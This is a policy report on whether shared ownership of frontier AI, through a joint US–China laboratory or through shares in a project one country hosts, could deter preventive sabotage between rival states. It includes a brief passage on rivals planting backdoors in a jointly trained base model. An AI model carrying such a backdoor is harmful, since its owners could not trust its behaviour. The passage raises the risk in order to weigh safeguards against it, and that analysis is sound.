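# Shared ownership of frontier AI as a deterrent to preventive attack between rival states

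## Why a state might attack a rival's AI project, and what a stake could change

Under shared ownership of frontier AI, rival states hold claims on the same leading AI project. These claims, or stakes, can cover the project's future benefits, decisions about it, or both. They are meant to deter governments from striking the project's data centres, corrupting its training runs or racing to overtake it, because a government that holds a stake would lose something by doing so. Most proposals concern the United States and China, and range from a jointly run laboratory to shares in a project that one of the two countries hosts.

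Two states can agree on how to share a project while they are roughly equal, but if the project succeeds, one may become strong enough to ignore the agreement. This problem predates AI. Rivals have shared coal, uranium, oil, factories and pipelines, and some kept their shares while others lost them. With AI, the state ahead in development (the leader) would be asking the state behind it (the laggard) to accept a promise that is only worth something if the leader keeps it after winning.

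### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A preventive attack is force or sabotage that a state uses now because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the state believes is imminent. Writers on AI often call both "pre-emptive", although a strike on a data centre still years from threatening anyone is preventive.

Preventive attack is puzzling if leaders are rational. War destroys things, so some peaceful division of the same goods should leave both sides better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon offered two explanations for why states miss such bargains. States may hide or bluff about their strength and resolve. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

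In Fearon's model, state A makes a demand in each period, without end, and state B either accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war rises after the first period and then stays at the new level. From then on, A will demand the most that B would concede rather than fight. A cannot commit to demanding less, because no higher authority can enforce its promise. So in the first period B compares war now with a worse peace later. The most A can offer B is everything in dispute for that one period, and B will still attack if it expects a large enough decline relative to its costs of fighting.

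B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it fears that A will invade. Fearon interpreted the 1991 war over Kuwait similarly, arguing that Iraq was never going to invade the United States but would have had great bargaining leverage over it if Iraq had come to dominate the oil market. Better communication alone would not prevent war in the model, because both states already agree about who is stronger and know each other's aims. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. A Russian promise to show restraint in the Balkans might have suited everyone, but nothing would have held Russia to it once Russia had grown stronger. Fearon thought this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

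How large must the shift be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general condition. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and they value each later period a little less than the one before, by a discount factor δ. The whole stream is then worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either state can fight at time t and secure an expected amount, M₁(t) or M₂(t), at the price of destroying part of the stream. Suppose state 1 is rising. The most it can give state 2 in the current period is the entire benefit, 1. For the future it can credibly promise only B − M₁(t+1), which is whatever remains after it has taken what it could by then win through fighting, since it would never settle for less. State 2 therefore attacks if

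M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

which rearranges to

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the growth in state 1's power over one period, and the right side is what the two states save by staying at peace. War follows when the growth is too large for those savings to offset.

For very patient states the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of victory and d is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys. As a hypothetical example, if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, attack becomes rational only if the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than 25 percentage points in a single period. If war would destroy only a twentieth, a jump of just over 5 points is enough. Sabotage differs from war because it seldom settles who gets everything afterwards, but the comparison suggests why methods of attack that destroy little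 are dangerous. The same total rise may not lead to war if it is spread over many periods, because the states can revise the division of benefits as they go.

Powell also described a motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that a war would be cheaper than arming indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State Dulles that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. A state facing ever-growing costs in an AI race could reason the same way.

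### Why AI might shift power that fast

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Those who expect AI to produce one usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes a route through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. The first country to achieve this might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close, and then use its AI researchers to develop weapons faster than others could counter them.

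According to Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, AI would give a state a decisive strategic advantage only if it increased military capability suddenly, because rivals can keep pace with gradual improvement through their own projects. The new capability would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence at above one half, though this estimate is a judgement and not based on a calculation.

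Fearon himself argues, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AI is unlikely to end the vulnerability of cities to nuclear attack. A disarming first strike would need thousands of untested steps to go right at once, and a defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find ways to deliver bombs without missiles. North Korea has a tiny economy but is still very hard to invade. On this view, a country that fell behind in AI would lose a good deal, but its nuclear weapons would still protect its territory and government.

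That argument seems strong on conquest but less complete on bargaining, where Fearon concedes that states can still compete by running nuclear risks. It also leaves the danger of attack partly unresolved because, as Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive to strike as one whose expectation is correct.

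If such an advantage did arrive, Powell's condition implies that a prior promise would be worth little. For patient states, the share that the laggard can count on after the shift is 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d), where p + Δ is the leader's new chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the disputed benefits that would be lost by fighting. When the leader is certain to win, this share equals d, so a leader whose weapons let it fight with almost no losses would have to concede almost nothing.

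### Would states sabotage a rival's project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on this fear. They expect that no great power would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance, and that capable states would threaten to sabotage any project they saw as a danger to their survival. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds.

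Hendrycks and Khoja think states already have the means to attack a rival's AI project. Frontier training needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily bury them. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a determined state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow a project down. To prevent accidental escalation, they recommend sabotage in graduated steps, talks about which activities would provoke it, and inspections that both sides can trust.

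Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja report, observed that a state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope. Defenders reply that threats still help by steering developers away from the riskiest methods and making them spend on protection. That is a fair answer to the claim that threats are useless, but these effects only slow the leader down, and the leader still has little to gain from stopping.

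Timing is also disputed. David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a recursion, in which AI improves AI, might take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. Even with that much time, the rival must be able to see the project's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to fall within a narrow range, tight enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but loose enough for foreign governments to watch each other's progress and interfere with it. Projects are visible and vulnerable at present because they need many thousands of advanced chips, but a change in how developers train models could end that.

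It is also uncertain whether governments would try sabotage at all. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states have the foresight to act in time, or that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when only months separate them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that spies and cyber commands need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. But preparing an attack is easier than ordering one. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to use sooner. An attack would then harm China's own plans. Katzke and Futerman see a danger that an attacker might wrongly persuade itself that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would stay limited.

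Some form of sabotage therefore looks feasible, at least while projects remain large and poorly guarded. The case that the threat of sabotage would produce stable restraint is weaker. Rehman's objection is also a reason to look at rewards. Mueller lists joint AI development among the measures that could make leaving a rival alone more attractive than attacking it, but adds that such rewards have their own credibility problems. He thinks they work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behaviour.

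### The shared-ownership argument as an inequality

Suppose the laggard holds a share s of a project worth V. Let q be the chance that the leader honours the share once the project has succeeded, L the laggard's loss if the leader dominates it instead, and A the value to the laggard of attacking now, counting the damage, the risk of retaliation and the time an attack would buy. The laggard holds back if

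q·s·V − (1 − q)·L > A.

Solving for q gives the credibility that the arrangement needs:

q > (L + A)/(s·V + L).

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the pattern matters. If V = 100, L = 100 and A = −20, attacking is costly but far better than domination. With a 40% share, the laggard holds back if it thinks the leader is more than 57% likely (80/140) to keep its word. Raising the share to 50% lowers this threshold only to 53%. If the share stays at 40% but the arrangement also halves the loss from domination, perhaps because the laggard keeps some capability of its own, the threshold falls to 33%.

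| Laggard's share of the project | Chance of honour needed if L = 100 | Chance of honour needed if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Having a share helps a good deal, but negotiating a larger one adds little. Even a promise of the entire project requires more trust than a 40% share combined with a halved L. Credibility and relative power matter more than the size of the share, increasingly so as the stakes rise. A government that believed domination would end the state might set L at 1,000. It would then need 94% confidence with a 40% share and 93% with a 50% share.

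More optimistic assumptions make a stake more likely to deter an attack. If the project were worth 1,000 and domination meant a loss of only 100, a 40% share would need only a 16% chance of being honoured. Similar reasoning lies behind the remark in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that a guaranteed share of AI-driven abundance would look very attractive next to the risk of nuclear war, but the main difficulty is guaranteeing that share.

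The dispute over how well sabotage works affects the value of A. If an attack takes few resources and is likely to succeed, A might rise to 0, and the 40% share (with V and L back at 100) would need a 71% chance of being honoured. Strong defences or a credible threat of retaliation might lower A to −60, and a 29% chance would then be enough. So if the critics of MAIM are right that sabotage works badly, shared ownership is easier to sustain but also less necessary.

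The value of q depends on what the leader chooses to do after power has shifted, but the formula treats it as fixed. If the project gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, the same success that makes V large can push q towards zero. The formula also combines two promises, to pay the laggard and to refrain from dominating it. A leader could keep paying for years and still dictate the laggard's foreign policy, so the kind of stake matters.

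### Profits, votes and possession

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing gives another state gains from AI that leave relative power roughly unchanged, such as money, medical technology or supervised use of a model at least one generation behind the best. Power sharing gives it capabilities or decision rights that change relative power. Justen's examples are the weights of a frontier model (the trained numbers that let anyone with enough computers run it), offensive military technology, and a veto over how the leader develops or deploys AI. The boundary is blurry because a large enough payment that can't be taken back also buys power.

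A share of profits is mostly benefit sharing. It raises s·V but has little effect on L. Money the laggard has already received is hard to recover, but future dividends depend on the leader's continued willingness to pay. Access to a model over the internet is weaker still, since the leader can switch it off at any time. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to give up its own most advanced AI development. Without a credible share of power, China could fear that the United States would break the deal and keep full control of the technology, and in a tense period it might decide that attacking American data centres was in its interest.

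A vote can reduce L if it is binding. A seat on an advisory panel does not reduce L if the leader's government can overrule the panel, and neither does a formal veto if the leader's staff can start a training run without the other side's consent. Whether a vote is binding depends on who controls the buildings, the computers and the people who operate them.

The strongest stake is possession of a copy of the weights, along with enough computing hardware to run them. A laggard that has both does not need the leader to keep paying or to respect a vote. The copy will become outdated as the leader trains better models, but nobody can take it back. This arrangement comes closest to Fearon's remedy for preventive war, in which a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by transferring away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon saw the old European practice of "compensation" as an example.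 A power that gained territory was expected to let others gain too, so that they would have less reason to attack it.

The leader then faces its own commitment problem, since the laggard may use what it receives to overtake the leader or to attack. Mueller warns that sharing technology can ease a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to do harm. Powell's analysis of bargaining over territory suggests that states can keep trading concessions without war if each one shifts the military balance only slightly, but that a single concession that shifts it sharply, such as the surrender of a mountain pass, can lead to war. Frontier model weights resemble the mountain pass because half a set is useless. Computing hardware is easier to divide, so a leader could hand it over in instalments while watching how the laggard behaved.

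Instalments only help while the leader still has something to fear from breaking the deal. Justen lists familiar ways to make promises credible, including treaties, inspections, reversible stages and valuable assets that a third party holds and releases only if both sides comply. He expects all of them to weaken as one state approaches a decisive strategic advantage, because by then it could absorb any penalty. The laggard may refuse terms it would otherwise accept if it merely believes that the leader will one day be able to defect with little penalty.

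## The proposal for a joint US–China laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposed that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. Each country's stake would be a copy of every model the laboratory builds. Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston. Seven weeks earlier, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that collaboration was the rational American response. The joint laboratory is their concrete plan for that collaboration.

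### Why a laboratory and not a promise to share

Goldstein and Salib argue that the state that is behind in AI has a motive for preventive attack. They reason that if both states acquired transformative AI at the same time, the existing balance of power would survive and neither would have that motive.

Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament a nonstarter because the models with military uses are the same ones that would speed up science, cure diseases and create wealth. Missile limits are easier to accept because a state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, which is partly why the United States and Russia could agree to the New START treaty. Their argument is persuasive against a permanent ban on frontier AI but weaker against a temporary one, since two states could stop training larger models for some years and keep using the ones they had.

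Their alternative relies on the fact that a model can be copied for almost nothing and that one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else's. A leader could therefore bring the laggard level at once by sending it the weights. Sharing the weights leaves the leader's civilian uses intact, but it gives up the leader's military advantage, which depends on what the rival lacks. Goldstein and Salib accept this and think a chance to rule the world is worth giving up for peace. A government that expects to win the race without being attacked would think it was giving up much more.

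Under the simplest deal, the US and China would each promise to share every frontier model, but either could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. A joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem by making the shared model the best available. Neither state then has to trust the other's account of what it has built, provided that no other laboratory is ahead.

The design has four parts:

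- A leading American laboratory and a leading Chinese one would merge their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. The example is OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek".
- Both governments would channel their AI investment into the merged laboratory, so that it could offer the highest pay and quickly gather the largest stock of computing hardware in the world.
- The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values.
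- The two countries would split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally.

Goldstein and Salib also expect a joint laboratory to be safer, because racing states skimp on keeping AI under control to save time, whereas a joint laboratory could take the time to be careful. But taking that time may conflict with the laboratory's need to stay ahead of everyone else. If it paused for a year over a safety problem and a private company did not, the shared model would no longer be the best, and the guarantee to both governments would lapse.

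### What a copy protects, and for how long

Once the weights are on servers in China, Washington cannot expropriate them, so possession lowers L in the inequality given earlier.

The copy has to be trustworthy, though. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), published six days before the OpenSeek proposal, warns that cooperation gives rivals the chance to plant backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. A base model trained by staff from both countries is an obvious place for one. Both national versions would inherit the backdoor, and a defence ministry that suspected this might refuse to use the model for anything important.

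A copy also goes out of date. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory's talent and money to keep it ahead of any secret competitor, but a secret project run by one of the partners would start with the laboratory's latest weights and whatever methods that partner's nationals had learned there, and would only need to improve on them. The partner would also have the hardware, since many of the chips that run models can also train them. Even the national versions could help hide some of this work. Much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from training after the base model is finished, so a government could make large gains while claiming to adapt the model to local values.

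It would be hard for the joint laboratory to stay ahead even if neither country cheated, because private companies own the leading American laboratories and the proposal does not ban them from competing. ITER, an earlier international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, also pools money and expertise from rival powers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it is nine years behind schedule and private start-ups are on course to overtake it. A fusion reactor would still be useful to its owners if it were finished late, but a joint AI laboratory would stop reassuring the two countries once it fell behind.

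The value of the copy also depends on how much compute a country has to run it. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with 10,000 times less inference compute than its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model, which is why compute would be split equally. But chips, unlike weights, wear out, and better ones replace them. If both countries began with equal stocks, and one then doubled its stock every year while the other could only maintain what it had, the ratio would be eight to one after three years, even without any confiscation. The split would have to cover future chips as well as existing ones, and whoever controlled the supply of new chips could quietly end it.

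Even equal possession might not mean equal power. The same model would be more useful to whichever country had more factories to build the weapons it designed. And if AI made a disarming first strike possible, two states with identical models might each fear that the other would strike first. Sharing the model would not remove this motive for pre-emptive attack.

### The day one party leaves

Goldstein and Salib do not say where the laboratory would be or what would happen if one government withdrew. Both questions matter a great deal because the host state would hold whatever cannot be copied. If the laboratory were in the United States, for example, Washington could shut out the Chinese staff and keep those assets.

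| Asset | What the United States keeps | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models | A full copy | A full copy |
| The model still in training | All of it | Nothing |
| The training data centre | All of it | Nothing |
| Methods | All of them | What its researchers know, if they can go home |
| Inference compute | Chips on its territory | Chips on its territory |
| New chips | Continued supply | What it can make or still buy |

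China would still be far better off than a shareholder whose account had been closed. The danger of the break would depend on how far the unfinished model was ahead of the last one both sides received. Powell's thresholds allow a rough estimate. They put the jump in a rival's chance of victory that would cause an attack at 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, and at about 5 points if it would destroy a twentieth. If, purely for illustration, each month of lead in AI is worth 3 points and the lead persists after the break, a laboratory that hands over new weights every six months could leave one side 18 points stronger overnight, which is enough to cause an attack in the less destructive war. Monthly handovers would limit the jump to 3 points, which is below both thresholds.

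Frequent handovers are therefore an easy way to improve the design, at least while progress is steady. If AI systems were doing most of the research and a month's lead were worth 30 points, even monthly handovers would be too infrequent. Both sides would need continuous access to the model during training, or split custody of the weights so that neither could use them alone.

Frequent handovers also make it easier for the laggard to leave. Suppose China joins while it is behind, receives the weights, then a year later brings its researchers home with the methods and resumes its own programme. It would lose its share in future joint models, but the United States would have lost its lead and could not get it back. Bucknall and colleagues note that even cooperation on AI safety research risks helping a leader's rival catch up or exposing sensitive information. They think research on verification,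 meaning ways to check what another party is doing with its AI, is better suited to cooperation between rivals. They cite as a precedent the American decision in the early 1960s to share with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons, whereas a merged frontier laboratory would reveal nearly everything.

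The lagging state fears that the host will shut it out of the laboratory just before a breakthrough, while the leading state fears that its rival will take the model weights and leave. If the laboratory were in China, Beijing rather than Washington would hold the unfinished model and the data centre. Two mirrored sites would protect both governments from a lockout but make it easier for either to continue alone.

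### The Multinational AGI Consortium

An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), described a single laboratory on neutral ground that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable work better than people. States that signed the treaty would require cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a set size on their territory, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, which frontier training runs now exceed many times over.

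MAGIC depends on exclusivity. A small group of vetted researchers would work on the models behind air-gapped networks, and members would not each hold a model. Members would share scientific results at first, such as medical discoveries, and later the economic gains from more general systems. In this report's terms, this is benefit sharing with some influence over the direction of research. A member that left after a dispute would keep the discoveries already published but would not have the model weights.

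MAGIC deals more directly with the risk of a secretly built successor, because any large training run outside its facility would be illegal and members would verify each other's enforcement. It could also stop when a system was not proven safe without a lawful competitor overtaking it. OpenSeek has neither advantage. But MAGIC concentrates everything in one building, and anyone who seized it would face rivals that had agreed not to build anything comparable.

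Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because of its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A neutral host has less reason than either superpower to seize the project, but a small one could do little to stop a superpower from seizing it. The proposal would also bind departing scientists with non-compete clauses. These might restrain an individual who wanted a better-paid job, but they would have little effect once a government had left the treaty and called its scientists home, because that government's own courts would have to enforce them. The proposal does not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

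### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

American and Chinese officials talked about AI more in 2026 than before, mostly about how to avoid accidents. At their Beijing summit in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

A dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, soon complicated matters. Chinese developers had been using the technique. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an early case in which researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to make 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In July, at meetings in Chengdu, American officials warned that some of this activity could be intellectual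 property theft. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. In September the United States publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

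Distillation gives the laggard part of what OpenSeek would offer, without the leader's consent. It cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers cautioned that it could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. Sources disagree about how much it has helped China. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason China has been closing the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, data and model design mattered too. A government that objects to a rival collecting its models' answers is far from willing to hand over the weights. Military use adds to the objection. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) drew on more than 80 papers and patents to show that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the output of OpenAI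 and Anthropic models.

The first round of the new dialogue took place in September, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Elon Musk had gone a little further, suggesting that leading American and Chinese companies evaluate each other's models (Ruberry, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, 2026). His suggestion was limited to joint testing, and none of the agreements the two governments announced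 provides for joint development through a shared laboratory, shared weights or a division of compute.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but he also said that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent told interviewers that Trump had set a firm line at Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China could still buy under licence. An equal split of inference compute would require Washington to reverse that policy.

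## Shares in a project that one country hosts

A joint laboratory would require the United States to hand over model weights and chips that it now tries to keep from China. Selling shares would be a much smaller step, because the leading companies already exist, foreign governments already own parts of some of them, and no data centre would have to move. The drawback is that the computers, staff and courts would all remain in one state, and the other states' shares would depend on that state's law.

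### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that ordinary companies develop AGI and that investors worldwide, including governments, own them. His most detailed example is a single American corporation with publicly traded shares, though several companies could compete under similar rules. Strategic rivals could also buy shares, perhaps capped at 20% for any one country. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo", since some large AI developers are already public companies.

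The model separates profits from votes. In Bostrom's illustration, every share carries a claim on profits, but a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders could receive Class C. In a hypothetical company with 990 Class A shares and 10 Class C shares, all earning the same profit, China could buy 200 Class A shares and would then have 20% of the profits but 1.8% of the votes. The Class C holders would have 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes.

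The host government would promise these owners not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom would like these promises written into laws and treaties, but thinks that even informal pledges, repeated from time to time, would be better than nothing. The company could also keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that the host government could not seize everything.

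Bostrom relies as much on self-interest as on pledges. American politicians and wealthy families who owned shares would lose money if their government seized the company, and they have the influence to object. Multinationals similarly bring prominent local families into projects in countries with unreliable courts. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may need influential shareholders more than defence contractors do, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs.

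The American government could still block a product, vet technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. Any government would want these powers over a dangerous technology. But a foreign owner would find it hard to tell whether an order was meant for safety or was an excuse to cut the owner off.

Bostrom concedes that shares might not end the race. The United States could restrict sales of its best AI on security grounds, and a rival that feared this might run its own project even if it owned a large block of shares and trusted Washington to respect them. He replies that shared ownership should be compared with the realistic alternatives, such as an American government project or a privately held company. A rival would have more reason to race against those, because it would have less prospect of sharing in the profits and no vote. At present, he writes,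 shares are certainly not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own efforts, though they might make those efforts smaller or less urgent. He can also imagine a rival stepping back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

The inequality given earlier partly supports this reply. With the first set of figures used there, a 20% share lowers the laggard's threshold for trusting the leader from 80% to 67%. But in the single-company version, Bostrom also suggests that governments could help the company gain a big lead, for example by restricting competitors' access to advanced chips. If that doubled the laggard's loss from domination and left V unchanged, the threshold with the share would be 82%, slightly higher than the 80% for a closer race with no share. For an American government project with the same big lead and no foreign owners, the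 threshold would be 90%. So Bostrom is right that selling shares is better than not selling them, but widening the lead can cancel the benefit.

Another weakness of publicly traded shares as a deterrent is that their owner can sell them. A government planning sabotage could sell most of its holding first and have little left to lose from the attack. A 20% block would be hard to sell quickly without lowering the price, so the sale might at least give some warning.

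### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments directly own most of the project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He published it as a work-in-progress note and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is unusually useful because it specifies who would own what and how voting would work.

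The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip supply. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and its members would stop training frontier models outside it. Half of its computing hardware would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches and divided model weights to guard against an American takeover.

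The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that follow the project's main rules, whether or not they join. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members, including companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes.

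An ordinary decision, such as the budget for the next training run, needs a simple majority. The United States can pass it with 52% even if every other owner objects, and the others can pass nothing without the United States. A major decision, such as deploying a new model, needs two-thirds of the votes. If the United States wanted to deploy a model that its partners considered unsafe, it would need almost 15 more percentage points from other owners. The table assumes that countries buy the whole 23% and that all the equity is voted.

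| Owners voting together | Share of votes | Simple majority? | Two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Yes | No |
| All other owners | 48% | No | No |
| United States and countries in good standing | 62% | Yes | No |
| United States and the eight other founders | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| United States and the buyers of the 23% | 75% | Yes | Yes |

Opponents need more than a third of the votes to block a major decision. China could not block one even if it bought the whole 23%. If every country in good standing sided with it, it would have 33%, just under a third, and would still need a founder's support.

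The main text of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. Six of the nine would have to support it, so any four could block it however little they owned. This does limit American power, but China would benefit only when four founders shared its view. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the requirement. Equity held by companies carries no votes, so selling it to them increases every other holder's share of the vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The American 52% would then be 67.5% of the vote, enough to pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty.

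MacAskill leaves China off the list of founders because he presumes the United States would not accept it as one. He still wants China to join, and he leaves Taiwan off the list to make that more likely, despite Taiwan's central role in making chips. As an ordinary member, China could vote and could buy equity and frontier chips. Selling it the chips would be a considerable concession given current American export policy. In return, China would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations.

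A country that stayed out could remain in good standing if it verifiably respected the same training limit and did not attack members, by cyber means or otherwise. It would receive:

- part of the reserved 10% of equity
- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in AI products
- a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty

A participating country would not gain the right to buy frontier chips. If it lost its good standing, it would lose the benefits of taking part and all AI-related trade. A country that attacked would therefore forfeit its stake, whereas it would lose ordinary shares only if the host confiscated them.

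The equity would be a small incentive. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. If every country qualified, China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive a little under 1% of the project. The commitment on sovereignty matters more because it could lower L, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break it. The members can also grant or revoke good standing by a two-thirds vote, and the nine founders together hold 67%.

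Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if outside countries expect the first AGI project to become, in effect, a world government, they may steal its weights or strike its facilities to prevent that. The note therefore recommends large benefits and credible reassurances for these countries, but expresses reluctance to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project. That reluctance is understandable, but it rules out an obvious way to make the reassurances credible, which is to give those governments enough power to resist if the project's members broke them.

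### The original Intelsat

Intelsat grew out of the space race. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win influence in developing countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology to build a network alone, but imposing it on other countries would have defeated the political purpose. The network also needed ground stations in other countries, which those countries had to build or allow Americans to build.

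Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up a communications satellite network with foreign partners. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The members provided capital and received satellite service, a return on their money and free access to technical information. They could also own the ground stations on their territory.

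Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at the start, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed partners with another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

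The United States obtained these favourable terms quickly by agreeing to renegotiate them later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, when the new talks began. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. Regional networks also became more acceptable. Intelsat faced growing competition from other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

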